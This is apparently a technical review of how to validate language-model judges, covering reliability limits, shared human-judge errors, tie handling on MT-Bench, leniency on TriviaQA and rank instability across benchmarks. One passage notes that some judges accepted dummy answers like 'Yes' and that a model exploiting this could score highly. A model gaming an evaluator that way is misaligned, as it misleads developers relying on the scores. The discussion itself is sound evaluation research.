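Averaging over more people reduces noise. If one person's scores have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* people as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In *BenGER*, a single reviewer of law exams had a reliability of 0.63. The formula predicts 0.84 for the average of three, the figure Nagl and colleagues report. The judge's correlation with that average is limited to the square root of the reliability, about 0.92, although they describe the reliability itself as the ceiling on agreement between the judge and people.

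On the 15 solutions written by models, the reviewers' average had a reliability of 0.87, so a perfect judge's scores could have correlated with it at about 0.93. The actual correlation was 0.64, or 0.69 after correcting for the reviewers' noise. The reviewers' disagreement therefore explains little of the judge's shortfall. Disagreement among annotators explains even less in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, where pairs of annotators correlated at 0.967 on average and the two small judges reached only 0.28 and 0.34.

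*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. These averages had a reliability of only 0.093, which implies a limit of about 0.30 on a judge's score. Averages over broader families of occupations had a reliability of 0.731, which implies a limit of about 0.85. According to the paper, these limits rest on assumptions, partly because raters within an occupation had rated different tasks. Some of what the calculation counts as noise may be real variation between tasks.

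Other research estimates the limit directly from the individual ratings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the limit from the number of people who rated each item and the variance of their ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) allows for some items having noisier ratings than others. Since the square of the limit should equal the correlation between two rounds of ratings, researchers can check the estimate by collecting a second round.

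Reliability also depends on which answers are in the sample. If real quality and noise have the same variance, reliability is 0.50 and the limit is 0.71. If the researcher chooses answers whose real quality has four times the variance of the noise, reliability rises to 0.80 and the limit to 0.89, even though people rate no more carefully.

High reliability doesn't show that people rated the right thing. Narayanan calculated reliability for the experts and crowdworkers whose ratings of 1,600 summaries correlated so differently with the same judge. These are the results for coherence, one of the four qualities rated.

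| Panel | Reliability of the average score | Highest possible correlation | Judge's actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Five crowdworkers | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The crowdworkers were consistent with each other, so noise can't explain the judge's near-zero correlation with them. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article a summary was about but hardly at all on which system wrote it, so a judge that matched them perfectly would be of little use for comparing systems.

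### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie. The next table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each judge's repeated runs and, on MT-Bench, between each judge and people.

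| Judge | With itself, SummaC | With itself, MT-Bench | With people, MT-Bench | Rough limit, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items.

The last column gives the limit on each judge's score from Spearman's rule, using the judge's alpha with itself and the alpha of 0.478 among people as the two reliabilities. These limits are only approximate because the rule applies to correlations rather than alphas. They suggest that a Qwen 3 judge with the same standards as people would have scored only about 0.52. Most of the difference between its actual 0.43 and a perfect 1 would then come from inconsistency in the judge and disagreement among people.

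Haldar and Hockenmaier tried two remedies for inconsistent verdicts on SummaC. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off the randomness made each judge's verdicts identical across runs but lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with the average single run. Checking self-agreement can reveal a problem, but it can't show that a judge is good, because a judge may return the same wrong verdict every time.

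Newer judges may be more consistent between runs. When Nagl and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini three times on the same law solutions, its scores for a solution had a standard deviation of 3.45 points out of 100. The scores of three human reviewers had an average range of 23.9 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 if the scores were roughly normally distributed. Inconsistency between runs was therefore a minor source of error for this judge.

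A judge's alpha with itself depends on the answers it scores, just as human reliability does. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a study for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model was unfit to judge. The same judge might pass that cutoff on answers that differ more in quality. The paper argues that researchers need human labels or varied prompts to learn about the judge itself.

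### Errors that judges and people share

The square-root limit assumes that the judge and people make unrelated errors. If both tend to overlook the same violations, agreement rises:

agreement = 1 − person's error rate − judge's error rate + 2 × share of answers both get wrong

The table applies this to a person and a judge who each mislabel 10% of a balanced set.

| Answers both get wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
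|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 8% | 96% | 0.92 |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 1 |

With 5% shared errors, the judge scores as well against this person as a perfect judge would, and it scores better than a perfect judge if they share more. For example, a person who checks answers quickly may accept a fluent answer that breaks a rule. A judge that is also swayed by fluent writing would agree with that person more often than a judge that noticed the broken rule.

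This doesn't invalidate the limit based on the most popular verdict, because that limit assumes nothing about correct labels. But it means a score above the square-root limit isn't evidence of superhuman judgement. Inoshita treats any result beyond an estimated limit as a warning that the estimate is too low, the test labels have leaked into the model's training data, or the researcher calculated the limit for a different kind of label.

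Language models can also agree closely with each other where people don't. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models from two companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, while human-human kappa was 0.17. Validating one model against the other would have given a far more favourable result than the human labels justified. The models may have shared errors or applied the categories more consistently than people did.

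The risk is greatest when the reference labels come from a model. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.71 among 13 judges on a dataset labelled by GPT-4, compared with 0.49 on two datasets labelled by humans. The paper suggests that the judges and GPT-4 had learned similar standards. However, correlations between judges are calculated without the reference labels, so the answers in that dataset may just have been easier to tell apart.

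Raters can also influence each other's errors. The experts rated the 1,600 summaries twice, and in the second round they could see their colleagues' first scores. Narayanan notes that their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the increase may have come from experts correcting real mistakes, and some from experts adopting each other's opinions. Adopting opinions raises reliability without making the labels more accurate, so the square-root limit is too high.

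### Disagreement that isn't error

People may also disagree because they have different but reasonable standards. If an instruction asks for a "friendly" reply, one person may accept a polite answer and another may expect warmth. Inoshita cites Barbara Plank's 2022 work on "human label variation", in which she showed that such differences are common in language tasks and questioned testing models against a single correct label.

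When people have different standards, treating the minority's labels as errors is misleading. Suppose half of the raters are strict and half are lenient, everyone applies their own standard perfectly, and the two groups disagree about 20% of the answers. Against randomly chosen raters, no judge can exceed 90% agreement. A judge that follows the strict standard can reach 100% agreement with the strict raters but only 80% with the lenient ones. Clarifying the raters' instructions or deciding whose standard matters would raise the limit for this judge more than adding raters would.

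A majority label hides how divided people were. If 51% of people call a reply friendly, a judge that labels it differently is marked wrong, just as it would be if everyone had called the reply friendly. A limit on a judge's score therefore applies only to a particular group of people using particular instructions and labels. Inoshita includes these conditions in the definition of the limit.

### Agreement and correctness

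All of these limits apply to how often a judge can agree with people, not how often it can be right. In the example with 10% human errors, the perfect judge disagrees with each person on 10% of answers, and the person is wrong in each of those cases. Similarly, in the example with the sentences about the pond and the fox, a judge that noticed the forbidden letter "e" would have lost a point if the annotator had overlooked it.

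Agreement does provide some information about correctness. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a limit on the accuracy of people whose correct labels are unknown. If being right is not negatively related between people, two people with accuracy *a* are both right at least *a*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so

average accuracy of the people ≤ √(human-human agreement).

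With 82% agreement, the average person can be right at most 90.6% of the time, which is close to the true 90% in the example.

The paper also gives a minimum for a model's accuracy, which is its agreement with the human label. This minimum holds if, when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. A judge whose agreement with the majority exceeds 90.6% would therefore be more accurate than the average person. The perfect judge passes this test with 97.2% agreement. The judge with 10% errors reaches 87.8% and doesn't pass, although its kappa with the majority was higher than the kappa between two people.

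The test's weak point is its assumption about what happens when the human label is wrong. A judge that shares people's errors would usually repeat the wrong label, so it could pass the test without being more accurate than they are.

Researchers can check for wrong human labels by rereading the answers on which the judge and people disagree, as Vetticaden and colleagues did with six responses from their simulated witness. But this favours the judge if it is the only check. Suppose a judge and a person are each wrong on ten of 100 answers, and five of those errors are shared. They disagree on ten answers, and a review of those ten corrects the person's other five errors. The five shared errors remain in the labels, so the judge now appears to be right on 95 answers when it is right on 90. Reviewing a random sample of the answers on which the judge and the person agree would let researchers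 estimate how many errors they share.

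## A controlled test with factual questions

When people disagree about an answer, it is hard to tell how much of a judge's low score comes from the judge's own errors. Thakur and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing a task on which people almost always agree. Their judges marked short answers to trivia questions and could see a list of accepted answers. A judge that does badly on such a simple task probably shouldn't be trusted on a harder one.

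Nine models each answered the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with reference answers, giving 3,600 answers in total. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and eight smaller ones from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, four of them chat models and four base models (trained only to continue text).

Eleven of the thirteen judges were language models that returned "correct" or "incorrect". The other two were string-matching rules. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, and the "contains" rule accepts it if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. Exact match accepted one of the 400 answers from the 13B Llama 2 chat model, while people accepted 226. This gap shows why researchers use language models to judge even trivia answers.

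The newest judges in the experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges. The experiment is still useful for comparing statistics, because we can check the same verdicts for agreement, accuracy of scores and accuracy of rankings.

### Agreement and errors in scores

People marked about 70% of the answers as correct. A judge that always returned "correct" would have agreed with them equally often, but its Scott's pi would have been −0.18. Most judges had high percent agreement, but their pi values varied widely. Llama-3 8B agreed with people more than 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59, while the three best judges had pi values of 0.87 or 0.88.

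The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the scores Thakur and colleagues published for each pair of judge and model. People gave the nine models an average score of 69.8%.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score it gave the nine models | Largest error in one model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4% | +7.5 points |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 71.2% | +8.3 points |
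| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6% | −4.3 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 72.4% | +14.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8% | +18.3 points |
| "Contains" rule | 0.64 | 55.0% | −21.5 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0% | +26.3 points |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 71.8% | +17.3 points |

Gemma 2B's average was only two points too high, although its verdicts were the least reliable. It overrated some models and underrated others, and the errors mostly cancelled out.

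Thakur and colleagues report that judges with more than 90% agreement could still misstate a model's score by more than 10 points. This can't happen when both figures describe the same answers:

error in the score = (wrong acceptances − wrong rejections) ÷ answers

disagreement = (wrong acceptances + wrong rejections) ÷ answers

The error in a judge's score for a model is never larger than its rate of disagreement with people on that model's answers, so a judge with 90% agreement is at most 10 points off. The finding can therefore be true only of a judge's average agreement over several models. For example, Llama-3.1 8B's pi implies average agreement of about 91%, but it scored the 13B Llama 2 chat model at 70.5% when people gave it 56.5%, so its agreement on that model's answers can't have been higher than 86%. A validation that pools answers from many models can hide a model that the judge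 grades badly.

The best judges also had trouble scoring the 13B chat model. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B overrated it by 7.5 and 8.3 points, while their errors on the other eight models were all 3.5 points or less. The paper's abstract gives the best judges' largest error as 5 points, which is correct for GPT-4 Turbo but not for the two Llama judges.

A later version of the paper replaced Cohen's kappa with Scott's pi, but its account of pi also contains a mistake. One appendix defines pi correctly, but another, which gives the formula in terms of true and false positives, uses Cohen's definition of chance. The paper doesn't make clear which formula produced the results, but the choice hardly affects them. The two statistics differ by about 0.01 for Llama-3 8B, which was much more lenient than people, and negligibly for the best judges.

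### Rankings of the nine models

The best judges of individual answers were not clearly the best at ranking models. Thakur and colleagues drew six of the nine models at random, calculated Spearman's rho between each judge's ranking and the human ranking, and averaged rho over five draws. The next table also gives rho for all nine models, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Rho, average of five draws | Rho, all nine models |
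|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains" rule | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Most of the gap between the published average correlations for a rule that only searches for a string (0.99) and for Llama-3 70B (0.93) comes from the random draws. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B rank all nine models in the same order, so their true correlations with the human ranking are equal, even though their published averages are 0.98 and 0.93.

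Across all nine models, the "contains" rule put one more pair in the same order as the human scores than either GPT-4 Turbo or Llama-3 70B did. People scored the 13B Llama 2 base model at 72.75% and the 70B chat model at 72.25%, a difference of two answers in 400. The rule kept that order, and the other two judges reversed it. All three also reversed one other pair. String matching ranked these models about as well as a good judge, but this doesn't show that it ranks models better.

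The rule ranked the models well because it scored every model too low by a broadly similar amount, between 10 and 22 points. These errors barely affected the rank correlation, but they distorted the distances between models. People put GPT-4 Turbo 7.75 points ahead of the second-best model, while the rule put it only two points ahead. The rule's scores would therefore have misled a developer deciding whether the better model was worth a higher price, even though the ranking was nearly perfect.

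Ranking the nine models was also partly easy because their human scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%. When the better judges reversed the order of two models, the models' scores were nearly always within a few points of each other.

### Lenient judges

Ten of the eleven language-model judges gave the nine models a higher average score than people did. The other, GPT-4 Turbo, gave an average about one point lower.

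Thakur and colleagues tried to measure leniency separately from accuracy. They assumed that a judge gives the correct verdict on a share *c* of answers and guesses on the rest, returning "correct" with probability *g* whenever it guesses. This gives

share of correct answers accepted = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*

share of incorrect answers accepted = (1 − *c*) × *g*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *c*, so *c* equals Youden's J. The leniency estimate, *g*, was 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo.

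The paper treats any *g* above 0.5 as lenient. At 0.5, a judge wrongly accepts incorrect answers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects correct ones. But 70% of these answers were correct, so equal error rates would produce more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances and make the scores too low. *g* has to equal the share of correct answers, about 0.70, to leave the average score unchanged. By that standard, GPT-4 Turbo was almost neutral, and most of the other judges were still lenient.

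Some of the estimates also conflict with the published scores. With a *c* of 0.68 and a *g* of 0.19, JudgeLM (a model trained specifically for judging) should have given an average score of 0.68 × 69.8 + 0.32 × 19 = 53.5%, but it gave 74.5%. The estimates reproduce the average scores of six judges to within about a point but miss those of the other five by at least 5 points. The published scores are therefore better evidence of leniency than the estimates.

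Among wrong answers from the 7B Llama 2 base model, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 97%. They rejected only 34% and 23% of the incomplete answers. One incomplete answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify the last three.

The human annotators had an explicit rule to mark incomplete answers wrong. The judges' prompt, as printed, doesn't include this rule, so some of this leniency may have come from the instructions. In a separate test, longer prompts with detailed guidelines slightly improved the best judges but lowered the agreement of several weaker ones.

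### Recalculating the human baseline

Thakur and colleagues concluded that even the best judge was well behind people, with a pi of 0.88 compared with 0.96. The two figures come from different comparisons. For the human figure, three people labelled the same 1,200 answers, and the researchers compared each person with the majority vote of all three, which included that person's own vote. They compared the judges with a single person's labels.

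The published figures are enough to estimate how well one person agreed with another. Three people who give binary verdicts either all agree or split two to one. In a split, one of the three people disagrees with the majority, and two of the three pairs disagree. People therefore disagree with each other exactly twice as often as they disagree with the majority.

On average, people agreed with the majority on 98.5% of answers, so they disagreed with it on 1.5%, and pairs of people disagreed with each other on about 3%. The difference between pi and 1 is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so it also doubles, from 0.038 to 0.076. This gives a pi of about 0.92 for pairs of people.

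| Comparison | Percent agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| One person and a majority that includes them (published) | 98.5% | 0.96 |
| One person and another person (calculated) | 97% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3 70B and one person | about 95% (calculated) | 0.88 (published) |

The gap between the best judge and people shrinks from 8 points to about 4. If people make unrelated mistakes, the majority of three is almost always right, so the published 0.96 is roughly what a perfect judge would score against one person. Llama-3 70B was about 4 points below a typical person and 8 below a perfect judge.

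The new figure is approximate because people and judges didn't label the same set of answers. Half of the 1,200 answers came from Llama-3.1 70B, which was not one of the nine models in the main experiment, and none came from the 13B chat model that was hardest for the judges.

### Newer judges on similar questions

The closest follow-up suggests that newer judges have mostly closed this gap. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and had four models answer freely. The judges received the correct option as a reference answer. Two people labelled about 800 answers from each set, and the researchers kept only the questions that both labellers considered specific enough to have a single correct answer.

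The judges and the first person were both compared with the same second person, so the human baseline is fair. Recent models as small as Qwen3 4B came close to human-human agreement on Scott's pi, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the human-human range. Older models such as Llama 2 7B did poorly.

The reference answer mattered more than the judge's size. On mathematics problems that a program could check, DeepSeek V3 had a pi of 0.98 with the correct answer and 0.72 without it. Qwen3 1.7B, a model several hundred times smaller, reached 0.97 with the answer. Judges in the TriviaQA experiment also had reference answers, so their results don't apply to judges without them.

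In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two people on 400 short answers from five datasets. The judge's Cohen's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.95. The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which tends to raise kappa, so these values aren't directly comparable with the 0.88 on TriviaQA. They can still be compared with each other because the judge and both people labelled the same answers, and the judge did as well as a person.

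### What carries over to harder tasks

High agreement on short answers doesn't guarantee high agreement on longer ones. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and its judge checks each answer against several criteria. Two people agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. The judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). It disagreed with each person about twice as often as they disagreed with each other, and it was usually too lenient.

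Leniency doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks either. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) validated a judge on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 10.8% that people had accepted and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. Because nearly all the errors were rejections, the judge scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while people scored it at 72.0%. Many of the disputed answers were consistent with the facts but incomplete. This judge was too harsh on incomplete answers, whereas the trivia judges were too generous, so the direction of the error depends on the standard people apply as well as on the model.

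Even on the trivia questions, a judge that agreed well with humans on ordinary answers could still misjudge unusual ones. Thakur and colleagues replaced the models' answers with "Yes" or "Sure", and Llama-2 70B, which had a pi of 0.69 on real answers, marked many of these replacements correct. A model that learned to exploit such a weakness would get high scores from a judge that had passed validation.

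A judge's agreement with humans can depend greatly on the task, as two benchmarks that used GPT-OSS-120B show. In *ListQA* (2026), the judge checked 3,313 items in factual lists and agreed with people on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.79. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), it graded 100 answers to public health questions on several qualities. For faithfulness, its kappa with the two human reviewers was between 0.6 and 0.7, at least as high as the reviewers' kappa with each other. For factual consistency, the reviewers had a kappa of 0.46 with each other, but the judge's was only 0.06 with one reviewer and 0.17 with the other.

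## Tests of 21 judges on three benchmarks

GPT-OSS-120B judged factual lists well and some qualities of public health answers badly, but these were separate studies, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judges from nine companies the same prompt on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges dated from spring 2024 to March 2026. The researchers switched off or limited reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so the scores may understate what some of those models can do.

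In all three benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, who chose the answer they preferred or called a tie. JudgeBench (2024) has 350 pairs labelled by which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows percent agreement with the human label, followed by Cohen's kappa.

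| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2%, 0.435 | 83.1%, 0.653 | 93.7%, 0.873 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.406 | 64.5%, 0.289 | 82.9%, 0.616 |

Norman and colleagues call the difference between the two figures "kappa deflation". It averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench across all 21 judges. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell answers apart. It does overstate this, but the chance correction alone cannot explain the size of the gap on MT-Bench.

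### Ties on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues seem to have calculated percent agreement and kappa on different sets of MT-Bench comparisons. For percent agreement, they used only comparisons where people picked a winner. Their definition of kappa doesn't exclude ties, and the published values make sense only if kappa included them.

When both statistics come from the same items, the usual formula for kappa fixes the gap between them:

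agreement − kappa = (1 − agreement) × chance agreement ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the comparisons that had a winner. If the two answers won equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, kappa would be 0.70, and the gap between raw agreement and kappa would be 15.1 points. If chance agreement were one third, the figure Norman and colleagues give for MT-Bench, kappa would be 0.77 and the gap would be 7.5 points. The published kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%, which with two labels means a split of about 81 to 19.

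Human labels on MT-Bench are much more balanced than that. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 432 wins for one side, 410 for the other and 357 ties among 1,199 human labels. If the kappa calculation included ties, chance agreement was probably between 33% and 40%. A kappa of 0.511 would then mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 67% to 71% of all comparisons, well below 84.9%.

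The other two benchmarks support this explanation. With two equally common labels, the gap should equal the judge's rate of disagreement. The averages below come from the published values for all 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average disagreement | Average gap between agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 16.9 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

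Where the labels always name a winner, disagreement accounts for nearly all of the gap. On MT-Bench, about 22 points are left over.

Soumik (2026), a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, provides a more direct check. It tests five of the same judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and keeps ties in both statistics.

| Judge | Agreement without ties (Norman and colleagues) | Kappa (Norman and colleagues) | Agreement with ties (Soumik) | Kappa (Soumik) |
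|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.447 | 66.0% | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 65.0% | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 65.0% | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 63.5% | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 58.0% | 0.358 |

For the first four judges, kappa is nearly the same in both datasets, but percent agreement differs by 17 to 19 points. Agreement exceeds kappa by 20 to 22 points in Soumik's data and by 38 to 40 points in Norman and colleagues' data. Roughly half of the larger gap therefore probably comes from leaving ties out of one statistic but not the other. This is an inference from published figures, and a recount of the individual verdicts could test it.

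Ties matter so much because people use them far more often than judges do. In Soumik's sample, people called a tie 24% of the time, while four of the five judges did so 3% or 4% of the time. A judge that never returns a tie gets every comparison that people called a tie wrong. If it picks the same winner as people in 83% of the rest, its agreement over all comparisons is 0.83 × 0.76 = 63%, which is about what Soumik measured. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in 21 judges, most of which Soumik did not test. Those judges returned ties in 6.7% of verdicts on MT-Bench, while people did so for 30% of pairs.

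Matching the human tie rate isn't enough to fix this. Claude Sonnet 4 also called a tie about 24% of the time in Soumik's test, but it had the lowest agreement of the five because its ties were often on different pairs from the human ones. When Soumik had it reason step by step before its verdict, its tie rate fell to 4% and its agreement rose to 65%.

Kappa is higher than Krippendorff's alpha when two raters use the labels at different rates, as in the bias problem described earlier. On RewardBench, kappa and alpha are identical to three decimal places for every judge. On MT-Bench, kappa is higher for all 21 judges, by 0.005 to 0.020. The difference is 0.015 even for Kimi K2.5, which showed almost no preference for the first or second answer. That difference would be odd if the only labels were "first" and "second", but we would expect it if people returned many ties and judges returned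 few.

Norman and colleagues explain the large gap on MT-Bench differently, writing that balanced labels raise chance agreement. But if both raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are equally common. It is 33% for three equally common labels, 50% for two, and 90.5% for two labels split 95 to 5. Norman and colleagues also attribute the smaller gap on RewardBench to imbalanced labels, but they had randomised the order of the answers there, which made the labels roughly balanced. The gap is smaller mainly because the judges were right more often, in 91% of cases on average.

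Percent agreement without ties shows whether a judge picks the same winner as people when people have a preference. Including ties also shows whether the judge recognises answers that people consider equally good. Some researchers instead count a tie as half a win for each side. Measuring how much the chance correction lowers a judge's score requires computing percent agreement and the corrected statistic on the same items.

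### GPT-4 in the original MT-Bench study

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports the effect of ties. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

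| Raters compared | Ties kept | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports agreement of over 80%, which is true only when ties are left out. Leaving them out removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%) between GPT-4 and people on the first question.

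If the paper's own rates for random guessing are taken as chance agreement, 85% agreement without ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, and 66% agreement with ties corresponds to about 0.49. Subtracting the kappa with ties (0.49) from the agreement without ties (85%) mixes the two columns and gives a "deflation" of 36 points for a judge from 2023, close to the 38.6 points that Norman and colleagues report.

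GPT-4 matched people about as often as they matched each other, whether or not ties are included. It is less clear how close GPT-4 came to the best possible score, which Zheng and colleagues estimate by comparing each person with the majority vote. On the first question, this limit is 81% with ties and 90% without, so GPT-4 fell short by 15 points with ties and 5 without. Both limits are somewhat too high because each majority includes the vote of the person being compared with it.

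Counting reversed verdicts as ties can raise or lower a judge's agreement, depending on how often people call ties. When Soumik applied this rule to Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement on MT-Bench rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is clearly better, the rule lowered all five judges' agreement by 1.5 to 11 points. A tie there is always wrong, so the rule discarded verdicts that were correct in one order.

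### Changes in rank between benchmarks

The problem with ties doesn't affect Norman and colleagues' finding that a judge's rank depends on the benchmark. These are the ranks by kappa for five of the 21 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
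| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. The paper's text places Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark, but its table of ranks has Opus fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind GPT-OSS-120B.

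The judges' ranks change most between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks. Across all 21 judges, Spearman's rho is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of them. A developer could therefore have used JudgeBench results to predict the judges' order on RewardBench fairly well, but not their order on MT-Bench.

Part of the reason is that the judges' scores on MT-Bench are very close together. Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 there, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The 95% interval for a typical judge on MT-Bench is about ±0.03 by McHugh's formula. The 13 judges ranked fifth to 17th are within 0.035 of each other, so many of their ranks could easily change with a different sample of questions. Comparisons between two judges are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because the judges labelled the same items. Norman and colleagues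 give no intervals because they used every item in each benchmark. But the benchmark is still a sample for a developer who wants to know how a judge will do on other answers.

Llama's fall of 15 places exaggerates its decline, since it led Minimax M2.7 by only 0.035 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, however, Llama's kappa was 0.283 and Minimax's was 0.715, a difference far too large to be explained by the small sample of 350 items.

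The benchmarks' labels also measure different things. MT-Bench labels record people's preferences, and people in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other on only 63% to 67% of comparisons when ties counted. By the earlier square-root rule, no judge could have agreed with them on more than about 82%. JudgeBench labels depend on which answer is correct, which leaves more room for a better judge to score higher. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have seen almost no improvement in judging over two years of new models.

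How ties are treated can also change a judge's rank within MT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 13th by kappa but sixth by percent agreement without ties. One plausible reason is that it picked the right winner about as often as the top judges but matched fewer of the human ties.

The order of the top two judges on JudgeBench is also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher percent agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% vs. 95.6%) but lower kappa (0.841 vs. 0.875). Because both judges are almost always right, they must use the two labels at nearly the same rates. Their chance agreement should therefore be nearly equal, and the judge with higher percent agreement should also have higher kappa. The two statistics may cover slightly different items here too, perhaps because one excludes cases where the judge gave no winner.

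### Fixed answer order on RewardBench

The standard program for loading RewardBench puts the chosen answer first in every pair. Norman and colleagues point out that this makes Cohen's kappa 0 for every judge. The human label is always "first", so chance agreement equals observed agreement, as it did when the judge always returned MET.

Kappa therefore can't distinguish a judge that recognises the better answer from one that favours the first position. Percent agreement is even more misleading, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%.

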